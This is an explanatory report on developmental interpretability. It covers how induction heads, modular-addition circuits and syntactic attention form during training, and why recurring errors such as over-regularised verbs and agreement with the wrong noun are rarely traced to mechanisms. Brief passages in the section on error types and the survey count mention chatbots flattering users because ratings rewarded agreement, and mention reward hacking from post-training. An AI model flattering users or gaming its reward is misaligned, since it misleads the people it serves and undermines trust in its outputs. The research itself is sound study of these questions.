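# Why developmental interpretability explains correct mechanisms more often than systematic errors

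## What is a developmental explanation, and what counts as a systematic error?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Researchers examine copies of a network saved at intervals as it learned, and try to work out when and why a given mechanism appeared. Their best-known results concern things that networks do well. The standard example is the induction head, a small mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Far fewer results trace a recurring mistake to a mechanism that formed at a known time for a known reason. Explaining this difference first requires defining what a developmental explanation contains and which mistakes it could be about.

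### Networks, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, called neurons, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which starts out random and changes during training. A language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. The loss is a number calculated from these probabilities, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on a batch of text, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. Designers choose the data, the loss and the architecture, but they don't write rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. Any such rules the network learns come from the weight changes.

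A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Some research groups publish long series of checkpoints, and the field relies heavily on these because companies mostly keep theirs private. The Pythia models, trained on a public collection of text, are a common choice. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra said that companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

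As an input passes through the network, each neuron takes on a value, called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, either in one neuron or as a direction across many (roughly, a fixed weighted combination of them). Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if, beyond correlating with the property, turning it up or down changes what the network does.

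A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after the last layer *L* is

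h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to L,

where h_0 represents the input words and the other terms are the contributions of each layer. One consequence will matter for errors. A component can do its own job correctly and still have little effect on the answer, if larger terms in the sum point elsewhere.

Researchers usually check claims about what a circuit does by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what the network does without it. A related technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Kendiukhov (2025), *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, researchers save one component's output while the model processes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, then paste it into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component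 has a causal role in recalling the city.

### Two senses of "developmental interpretability"

Most interpretability research applies these tools only to the finished network. Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, compared this to doing biology without evolution. An appealing explanation of a structure's purpose can be wrong because the structure is left over from earlier in training, much as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails.

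Image classifiers, for example, often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. The network does not need these neurons to recognise cats, although it is natural to assume that it does. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, recounts how one group of researchers found that such neurons damage performance, and how a later group identified them as a remnant of early training.

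Saphra proposes that researchers run whatever analysis they use on the final checkpoint on several earlier ones too. She grants that some simple claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, and that causal claims need experiments as well as observation. In her own example, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might just have held models that were learning more slowly and would join the other with more training. Only the checkpoints could rule this out, by showing that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on.

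That is the broad sense. The narrow sense is a specific research programme. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed to organise the subject around phase transitions as singular learning theory defines them. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, that deals with models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. It treats learning as a probability distribution over all possible weights, which shifts as data comes in. The distribution favours regions of weight space with low "free energy", approximately

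F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where *n* is the number of data samples, *L* is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solutions there are. With little data, a simple and somewhat inaccurate region can win. As *n* grows, the accuracy term outgrows the complexity term, and at some point the distribution jumps to a region that is more complex and more accurate. The jump is the phase transition.

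A real training run is a single path through weight space, however, and a distribution over weights is a different object. Hoogland and colleagues say openly that the link between the theory's transitions and the sudden changes people see in training is a conjecture. They also offer only as a working hypothesis that enough structure forms in transitions to make them a good organising principle, and they list ways in which the programme could fail. One of these bears directly on errors: large structures might form in transitions while almost everything else accumulates gradually, with no marker of the change. If systematic mistakes belong to the gradual part, the narrow programme will tend to miss them. So the broad sense is the safer one for a question about errors, and the term carries that sense from here on unless "narrow" stands in front of it. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues keep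 the name for research that explains how structure develops, and put research that aims to forecast and steer training under "interpretability across time".)

Outside singular learning theory, "phase transition" more loosely means a qualitative change in behaviour or internal structure within a short stretch of training. Behaviour and structure need not change together. In grokking, which occurs in some small networks that learn arithmetic, accuracy on unseen problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, but the circuit responsible grows steadily throughout the flat period. Researchers can track this growth with a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that shows a mechanism forming before behaviour changes. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then compute it backwards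 over the saved checkpoints. This requires someone to understand the mechanism first, so it is hard to do for an error that nobody has reverse-engineered.

### The four parts of a developmental explanation

A full developmental explanation of a behaviour supplies the following:

1. The mechanism: which circuit or features produce the behaviour.
2. The time: when in training the mechanism formed.
3. The cause: what in the data, the loss or the rest of the training set-up led it to form.
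4. The test: an experiment that changes the supposed cause, or blocks the mechanism, and shows the behaviour changing as the explanation predicts.

Most published accounts supply only some of the items on this list. According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit analysis examines a single model, and often a single checkpoint. Such a study can describe a mechanism and ablate it, but it does not establish when the mechanism formed or what caused it. A study that plots test scores over a hundred checkpoints may show when a behaviour appeared without identifying the mechanism behind it.

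Ablation, or shutting off a component in the finished network, shows only that the component matters in that network. Saphra gives the example in Quanta Magazine of a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that removing it breaks things for reasons unrelated to French. Ablation also doesn't show that the component's formation caused the ability to appear. To test that, researchers have to interfere with training itself. Barez and colleagues describe one such experiment on masked language models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words. In these models, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure emerge abruptly, and grammar improves soon after. When the experimenters suppressed these patterns during training, the improvement came later.

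Testing a cause in the data means retraining the model on different data, which is more direct but more expensive. Researchers seldom do this at realistic scale. Barez and colleagues point to one exception, a project that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. Cost alone would leave many explanations without a tested cause, whether the behaviour they explain is right or wrong.

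### What makes an error systematic

A systematic error is a mistake that a network makes reliably on an identifiable class of inputs, judged by a standard stated in advance.

"Reliably" separates it from random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this distinction measurable. They took fixed models, put the same question to each at least 30 times in most experiments, and split the error into two terms:

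error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong option every time, and mostly variance if its answers scatter. In tests of models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. High-variance failures can do a lot of harm, but they are poorly suited to a developmental explanation because there is no stable wrong behaviour for a mechanism to produce.

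A systematic error must also affect a class of inputs, so that someone who understands the error can predict wrong answers on untested inputs. A model that always gives the wrong birth year for one obscure composer because of one bad web page doesn't meet this definition. In this report, misbehaviour means a systematic error in conduct, such as deceiving users or gaming a reward, rather than a wrong answer.

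Whether an output is an error also depends on the standard used to judge it. Hägele and colleagues remark that bias exists only relative to a target, which need not be anything the network trained on. In an example from Biderman and colleagues, a developer decides beforehand that an image generator, asked for a picture of someone in a given profession, should show women as often as US labour statistics count them there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women are 40 per cent of the profession but 20 per cent of the people in its training images. A generator that draws women 20 per cent of the time has matched its data, so it is not in error by the training loss. By the developer's standard, it errs in a predictable direction on an identifiable class of requests. Inspecting the circuits would not reveal this fault, because it exists only relative to a standard that the loss does not contain.

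Real cases are less clear-cut. Biderman and colleagues add that matching the share of women in the training data to the target does not produce the target either, so some of the gap arises during learning. Hägele and colleagues have notation that divides bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the designers intended.

### Four ways to go wrong

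Errors that look alike in a model's behavior can have quite different histories. Four kinds of history are worth distinguishing, though a single error may involve more than one.

Sometimes a model fails because it never formed the mechanism that the task needs. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1 per cent of the products right. A larger model did no better. The loss for each digit of the answer shows where learning stalled. The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest, later learned a third low digit, and never learned the four in the middle. A second network, trained on worked steps that the researchers gradually removed, reached 100 per cent. Its attention heads picked out pairs of digits, stored information about their products,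 and retrieved it when needed. The failing network's heads did not do this. The researchers could not ablate a missing mechanism, so they tested their explanation by adding a second loss that made the network predict a running sum. With this loss, the network learned to multiply.

That is a strong account of an error on the four parts overall, but it is weak on the cause. Bai and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of learning dependencies between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the distance is an artefact of writing numbers in a single line, and reports that 321 parameters are enough once the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid. The running-sum experiment does not show which explanation is right, because extra guidance might help in either case.

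In other cases, the error comes from a heuristic that the model learned early in training and kept. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs without computing what the task requires. Language models learn short-range word statistics before longer-range structure, so a model that writes "the keys to the cabinet is missing" might still be matching the verb to the nearest noun. Only earlier checkpoints can show whether a heuristic found in the finished network formed early or late in training.

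A network can also contain a sound mechanism whose output is outweighed by that of other components, since components add their outputs together. During the flat period in grokking, a network already contains a growing circuit for the correct rule, but memorised answers still dominate the output. If an error has this cause, ablating the competing components should restore the correct answer. This could explain some false statements by language models. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models can state a falsehood with high certainty even when they have the correct answer.

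Finally, the network may have learned exactly what its designers rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer agreement to accuracy, a chatbot that flatters its users has learned what the ratings rewarded. Barez and colleagues trace such flattery and reward hacking mainly to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a language model's initial training on text. Ablation could show where in the network the flattery comes from, but showing that the ratings caused it would require another training run with different ratings.

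## What have the best-known studies of correct circuits shown?

The usual evidence that developmental interpretability works comes from a few circuits that perform a task correctly. The published accounts of these circuits are less complete than their reputation suggests, and one mentions a systematic error only in passing.

### Induction heads

Barez and colleagues use the induction head as a case study in three separate chapters of their survey. Suppose a text so far reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. A person who notices the repetition will guess that C comes next. A transformer can arrive at the same guess with two attention heads in different layers:

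1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies to each position the identity of the token just before it. The third position now holds two pieces of information: its own token is C, and the token before it was B.
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, B, with the "token before" information at every earlier position. It finds a match at the third position and attends to it, which means that it draws its information from there.
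3. The induction head copies the token at that position into the running total. This raises the probability of C.

The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined the heads by a test on repeated strings of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token more likely.

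"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and looked for a link between induction heads and in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it receives more text. The paper measures in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). The gap then widened to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

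Most of this improvement came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained for the purpose. Induction heads appeared in the same window, along with a bump in the loss curve, the only stretch of training where the curve steepened instead of flattening out. Single-layer models, which cannot pass information from one head to a later one, had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

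The coincidence in time does not prove causation, and it is weaker evidence for the larger models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints each. As a rival explanation, they suggest that this may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and that induction heads are only one of several mechanisms this makes possible.

Their best answer to this worry is an experiment on the architecture. In a transformer, each position has a vector called a key, against which attention heads compare the current token. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position *j* with the key at the position before:

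new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With such a "smeared key", a head can match on the preceding token without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models should show it sooner. Both predictions came true. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, while granting that big models might use others as well.

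Olsson et al. (2022) also removed attention heads from trained models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. The removals also don't show what in the training data causes induction heads to form. The exact mix of text probably matters little, because small models trained only on internet books went through the same transition in which the heads form. Repetition in the text is the most obvious explanation, but it remains untested because all 34 models were trained on text that contains repetition.

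The error appears when Olsson and colleagues examine individual tokens. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better during the window at predicting phrases that had already occurred, but worse wherever a familiar token had a new continuation. The paragraph mentions Mrs Dursley before Mrs Potter. As the induction heads formed, the loss on "Potter" rose because the model put more probability on "Dursley".

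This mistake affects an identifiable class of inputs, has a plausible mechanism, and appears at a known point in training. Predicting repetition lowers the loss on average, so training presumably keeps both the induction head and the mistake. Olsson and colleagues were not trying to explain the mistake when they offered the example as a sign that induction heads explain the transition.

### Why the transition is sudden

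In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why induction heads form so abruptly. They trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters and asks for its label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them doesn't help and the network has to find the answer earlier in the sequence. For a long time the networks only chose between the two labels in the sequence and were right half the time. Then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

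All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The strongest head could reach 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven switched off. The heads add their contributions together, and each can largely compensate for the loss of the others. Ablating heads only one at a time would therefore have made nearly all of them seem irrelevant.

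From this it is tempting to infer that the sudden transition is just the sum of gradual changes in many heads. It can't be, because networks with a single working head in the second layer also had a sudden transition, usually a later one. Singh and colleagues found the explanation inside the circuit. They used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed one part of the computation at its ideal values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. This isolated three subcircuits:

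- copying the previous token forward,
- matching the current token to an earlier one,
- copying the label to the output.

Each of these improved along a roughly smooth curve when the other two were clamped. The plateau and the sudden drop appeared when the network had to learn all three together.

Their toy model shows why, and a version with single numbers in place of vectors is enough to see it. Suppose a network must learn *a*, *b* and *c* so that their product is 1, with loss

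L = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent changes *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because *b* and *c* are too small for changing *a* to help much. The numbers grow slowly at first, then each speeds up the others. If *b* and *c* are already 1 and *a* starts at 0.1, the rate for *a* starts at 0.9 and declines smoothly as *a* approaches its target. The sudden change in the first case therefore comes from multiplying numbers that all start small. Likewise, a previous-token head is of little use without a component that matches, which is itself of little use without one that copies.

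Singh and colleagues then varied the data. Adding more kinds of character delayed the transition because matching took longer to learn, while adding more labels delayed it because copying took longer. This study goes further than any other considered here in connecting a property of the training data to the formation of a named part of a circuit. However, it used an artificial task and a tiny network. It is an open question whether the same three parts determine how quickly the circuit forms in a model that learns from ordinary text.

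### Modular addition

The most thoroughly reverse-engineered model is smaller still. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others, and it generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

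The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number *a* on a circle by representing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where *w* is 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*. It can then combine two numbers with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

together with the matching identity for the sine. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if *c* is the right answer.

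With only one frequency *k*, the best wrong candidate would score about 0.998, nearly as high as the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. A wrong candidate that scores well at one of these frequencies scores worse at others, so the right answer's total is clearly the highest.

Nanda and colleagues checked this in several ways, most persuasively with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the part of the output outside the algorithm was mostly noise.

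They then ran versions of these two ablations on earlier checkpoints to get two progress measures. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation circuit improves. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when only those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should raise the loss only slightly if the network has memorised the examples, but sharply if it has come to rely on rotation.

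The two measures divide training into three phases. The network memorises the training data until about epoch 1,400. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the circuit is forming, although the ordinary training and test losses barely move. From about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network discards what it had memorised, and the test loss drops suddenly only in this "cleanup" phase.

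During the middle phase, then, the model had a sound mechanism, but memorised answers outweighed it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes these memorised answers as noise that hampers the general solution. Researchers can explain the wrong answers from that period about as well as the later right ones.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. Memorising thousands of separate sums requires larger weights than the rotation algorithm does, so weight decay favours rotation once both solve the training examples. To test this, they retrained the model with less weight decay, and grokking took much longer. Without weight decay or any substitute for it, grokking did not happen. With enough training data, the long gap between learning the training examples and generalising disappeared.

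These experiments explain why the network learns a general solution, but not why it learns this particular one. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that other researchers found transformers using either of two algorithms for modular addition, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza". The paper calls it an open problem to explain the training dynamics behind these algorithms as thoroughly as the algorithms themselves.

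The case has had an influence well beyond arithmetic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents it as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The progress measures, though, depend on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They say themselves that their measures are specific to this task and give no way of predicting when the transition will come. (The local learning coefficient, an estimate of how complex the solution around a given set of weights is, doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism first.)

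### Syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a 12-layer masked language model, on Wikipedia and books. BERT is a realistic language model, though small by current standards. In models of this type, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend from "nests" to its verb, "builds", while another links "nests" to "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by how often the best heads pointed to the word that a grammarian would link to the current one.

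In all three training runs, the structure appeared abruptly at the start of a steep drop in the loss, which lasted from about 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The model's grammar then improved sharply before the drop ended. The measure of grammar was how often the model gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in a benchmark of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation, across different random starting points, between how much of the structure a model had and how capable it was. Someone comparing only the final checkpoints might have wrongly concluded that the structure was a by-product. Chen and colleagues tested whether it was by retraining the model with an extra term in the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words.

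Barez and colleagues summarise the result as a delay in the model's learning of grammar, but Chen and colleagues report a stronger effect. When the penalty lasted throughout training, neither the structure nor the jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. A very late improvement is possible, since the analysis covers the first 300,000 steps, but the results give no sign of one.

A developmental explanation needs this kind of test, but this one is rather imprecise. The penalty applies to attention between grammatically linked words whatever the attention is for, and a model that can't attend from a noun to its verb has less information about the noun. So the experiment shows that the model needs this attention to learn grammar, but it gives less support to any particular account of what the heads do with it. Chen and colleagues also did not alter the text to find out what in it produces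 the structure. They suggest that the structure comes early because networks tend to learn simple strategies first.

Some of their other results suggest that syntactic attention, though apparently necessary for grammar, also interferes with something else useful. When it was penalised, the loss fell faster at first, with a sudden improvement at around 6,000 steps, which they attribute to an alternative strategy that normally loses out to syntactic attention. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training helped early on but hurt later. At 100,000 steps, a model penalised for only the first 3,000 was better than one trained normally, though the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs.

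### Circuits that change their parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that a mechanism can move within a model after it forms. All the studies above assume that it stays in place.

One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Models do this with several kinds of attention head, including "name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head began doing this after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, faded towards the end of training as a head in a later layer began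 to do the same thing. The model's performance hardly suffered.

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the steps of the name-completion algorithm in the finished network, devised measures of how much the answer depended on each step, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that determine the answer most directly. The scores did not shift when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm was also much the same in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

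This is good news for researchers who study a single checkpoint, but it also means they can misdate a mechanism. Suppose a researcher finds a name-mover head in the finished network and looks for the same head in earlier checkpoints. That head may well not have been moving names then, even if other heads already were, and the researcher would date the mechanism far too late. To find when a mechanism formed, researchers have to track the algorithm rather than the head, which requires knowing what the algorithm is.

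A component's usefulness can also vary. Heads that suppress repeated words lowered performance on this task in an earlier analysis of GPT-2 but improved it in the Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on this task, and they warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

### How complete the explanations are

The table grades the cases on the four parts of a developmental explanation.

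| Case | Mechanism | Time | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in language models (Olsson and colleagues) | Known in detail for small models | About 2.5–5 billion tokens | Architecture tested, data mostly not | Ablation and smeared keys; mostly correlational for large models |
| Induction heads in an artificial task (Singh and colleagues) | Three subcircuits | Known | Numbers of characters and labels | Clamping during training |
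| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Nearly complete | Epochs 1,400–9,400 | Weight decay explains generalisation, but not the choice of algorithm | Ablation and retraining |
| Syntactic attention (Chen and colleagues) | A pattern of attention, without a full circuit | About 20,000 steps | Suggested, not tested | Suppression during training |
| Name completion (Tigges and colleagues) | Known | About 2–8 billion tokens for name-movers | Not tested | Interventions on checkpoints only |

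Curve detectors are not in the table, although people often cite them beside induction heads. These are neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described them in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021, as part of a research programme that Barez and colleagues count among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability. Cammarata and colleagues successfully analysed the circuit in a finished network, but a developmental explanation would require a study of training checkpoints.

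The column for causes is the weakest. Only Singh and colleagues link the formation of particular parts of a circuit to particular properties of the data, and they did so in a two-layer network on an artificial task. It would be unfair to reject an explanation of an error because nobody has retrained a large model to confirm where the error came from, since hardly any explanation of a correct circuit would meet that requirement.

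The successes have much in common, whether or not researchers chose them for it. The networks are small, at least where the evidence is causal. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters but ablated only much smaller ones, and Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because even small models could do them.

Most of the behaviours are also very frequent, which makes their mechanisms easier to notice. Ordinary text is full of repetition and grammar, and in the two artificial settings the network had nothing else to learn. Olsson and colleagues remark that many behaviours of interest, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be microscopic on the loss curve, whereas induction heads produce a visible bump in a loss averaged over many thousands of tokens. A mistake that affects one prediction in a million would not be visible in that average.

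In every case the researchers also knew the right answer in advance and could easily score the model's output. They could build a sequence with an obvious continuation or a sum with one solution, then track how the model's score improved from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Such a number is much less informative about errors. Among other tasks, Tigges and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". They scored it by the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. A score near zero early in training could come from a model that has learned nothing about agreement, or from one with a systematic error, such as always matching the verb to the nearest noun and so getting half of a mixed set of sentences wrong.

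## Which systematic errors have been traced through training?

Developmental research seems to favour correct mechanisms. As a rough check, we sorted the studies in the learning dynamics chapter of Barez and colleagues' survey. The count below is our own, and another reader would probably arrive at slightly different numbers.

The classification includes each study for which the chapter reports a finding about something that forms or changes in a network during training. It leaves out datasets, tools, position papers and comparisons between finished models of different sizes. A study goes under "capabilities" if the chapter presents it as a study of something a network comes to do or know correctly, and under "errors" if it is about wrong or unwanted behaviour. All other included studies go under "neutral structure".

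| Group | Number of studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | About 20 | Induction heads, modular addition, recall of facts |
| Neutral structure | About 25 | The order in which features form, consistency across training runs |
| Errors | 10 | Reward hacking, permanent damage from bad data early in training |

Four studies could be classified differently. Two of the ten under "errors" concern models that memorise passages of their training data, which is unwanted but not exactly a mistake. Two under "capabilities" concern knowledge that is correct but that developers would rather a model didn't have. Moving either pair would change the number of error studies to 8 or 12, still fewer than the number of capability studies.

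The gap is wider for studies that identify a mechanism. About eight of the capability studies identify a circuit or particular attention heads. As the chapter describes them, none of the error studies does, though some identify features associated with bad behaviour. Nine of the ten error studies come from the chapter's closing part on safety, which is mostly about forecasting or preventing bad behaviour. The other, from an earlier part, is by Achille and colleagues, who found that degrading a network's data causes permanent deficits early in training but not later.

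One survey isn't enough to establish how much work exists. But a survey about AI safety would be expected to cover errors more than most, and this one's chapter omits four of the five cases below. It cites the fifth for how networks learn facts and for the circuits that retrieve them, but not for the false answers described in the same paper. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from which results people remember and repeat.

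The five cases also let us test a more specific hypothesis, that researchers do trace how errors develop during training but describe behaviour, training data or the loss surface far more often than circuits.

### Over-regularised verbs

Children learning English often say "came" correctly at first, then "comed" or "camed" for a while, and later "came" again. Many linguists took the wrong forms as evidence that a child had learned a rule, "add -ed", and was applying it too widely. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a network with no stored rules could go through the same stages.

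Their network converts the sound of a verb's root into the sound of its past tense. The input and output each have 460 units, with 211,600 connections between them, according to the University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012). Each unit stands for a combination of features across three successive sounds. An output unit adds up the weights from the active input units, and the further this sum exceeds the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on.

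If an output unit is off when it should be on for the correct past tense, the learning procedure adds a small amount to the weight from every active input unit and lowers the output unit's threshold by the same amount. If the unit is on when it should be off, the procedure does the reverse.

This design makes the error fairly easy to understand, because verbs that share sounds also share input units and weights. Each time the network gets a regular verb wrong, training strengthens the connections to the units for "-ed". After enough regular verbs, those connections can switch on "-ed" for "come" as well, even if the network used to produce "came". Further training on "come" then has to reverse this effect.

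Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that this was the wrong explanation of over-regularisation in children. One of their objections was to the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with a few very common verbs, most of them irregular, and had then added several hundred others, most of them regular. The errors appeared after this change. Pinker and Prince argued that the experimenters had produced the pattern by changing the data, and that children experience no such abrupt change.

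This is a serious objection to a theory of child development, but it helps explain the network's own errors because it identifies a cause in the training data and when it occurred. The switch need not be sudden. In *From rote learning to system building*, Plunkett and Marchman trained a later network on a vocabulary that grew gradually. They too say the size of the training set caused the network to move from rote learning to making errors on irregular verbs.

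The mechanism is less satisfactory. Pinker and Prince point out that no single unit or connection in the network corresponds to a word, a rule or an exception. The whole network is open to inspection and its learning rule fits in a short paragraph, but the error is spread over a great many weights, and there is no obvious part to ablate. (The wider argument was about whether human language needs mental rules. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won".)

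### Verbs that agree with the wrong noun

Modern language models make a similar kind of mistake early in training, when a common pattern overrides the correct one. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". Here "bike" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that can cause an agreement error. They tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They counted a model as right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

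Average accuracy changed little until somewhere between steps 256 and 512, and then rose. As with the agreement scores discussed earlier, a flat average can hide a wrong rule. Michaelov and Arnett checked for this by scoring each type of sentence on its own. For the verb "to be", the models went through three phases:

| Phase | What the models prefer | "The athlete near the bikes is" | "The athletes near the bike are" |
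|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Is" in nearly every sentence | Right | Wrong |
| From about steps 128–512 | The form that matches the nearest noun | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Later | Increasingly, the form that matches the subject | Improving | Improving |

In the first phase, the models' preferences match word frequency. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times in the training text and "are" about 0.82 billion times. For most other verbs the plural form is more common ("know" is about 12 times as frequent as "knows"), and the models began by preferring it. The early preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than for the other verbs, which fits this explanation because the pair has the smallest frequency ratio of those 15 verbs, roughly 2 to 1.

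Context length is a plausible explanation for the second phase. Other researchers have found that transformers first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. A model that has only reached pairs can make the verb agree with the word just before it, but not with a subject four words back. This explanation correctly predicts a delay for verbs such as "admires", which the models handle as two tokens, because choosing the right second token requires looking back two places.

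Michaelov and Arnett tested only the models' behaviour, not their internal workings, and they leave open whether the models follow word-pair statistics or have a more general ability to use a growing stretch of context. They describe the work as exploratory. They also did not change the word frequencies in the training text, so the support for frequency as the cause comes from comparing different verbs.

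*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports similar evidence from many other models. It covers more than 1,400 checkpoints, some from models that are not transformers. Three simple heuristics, one of them based on how common a word is, explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour without any reference to circuits.

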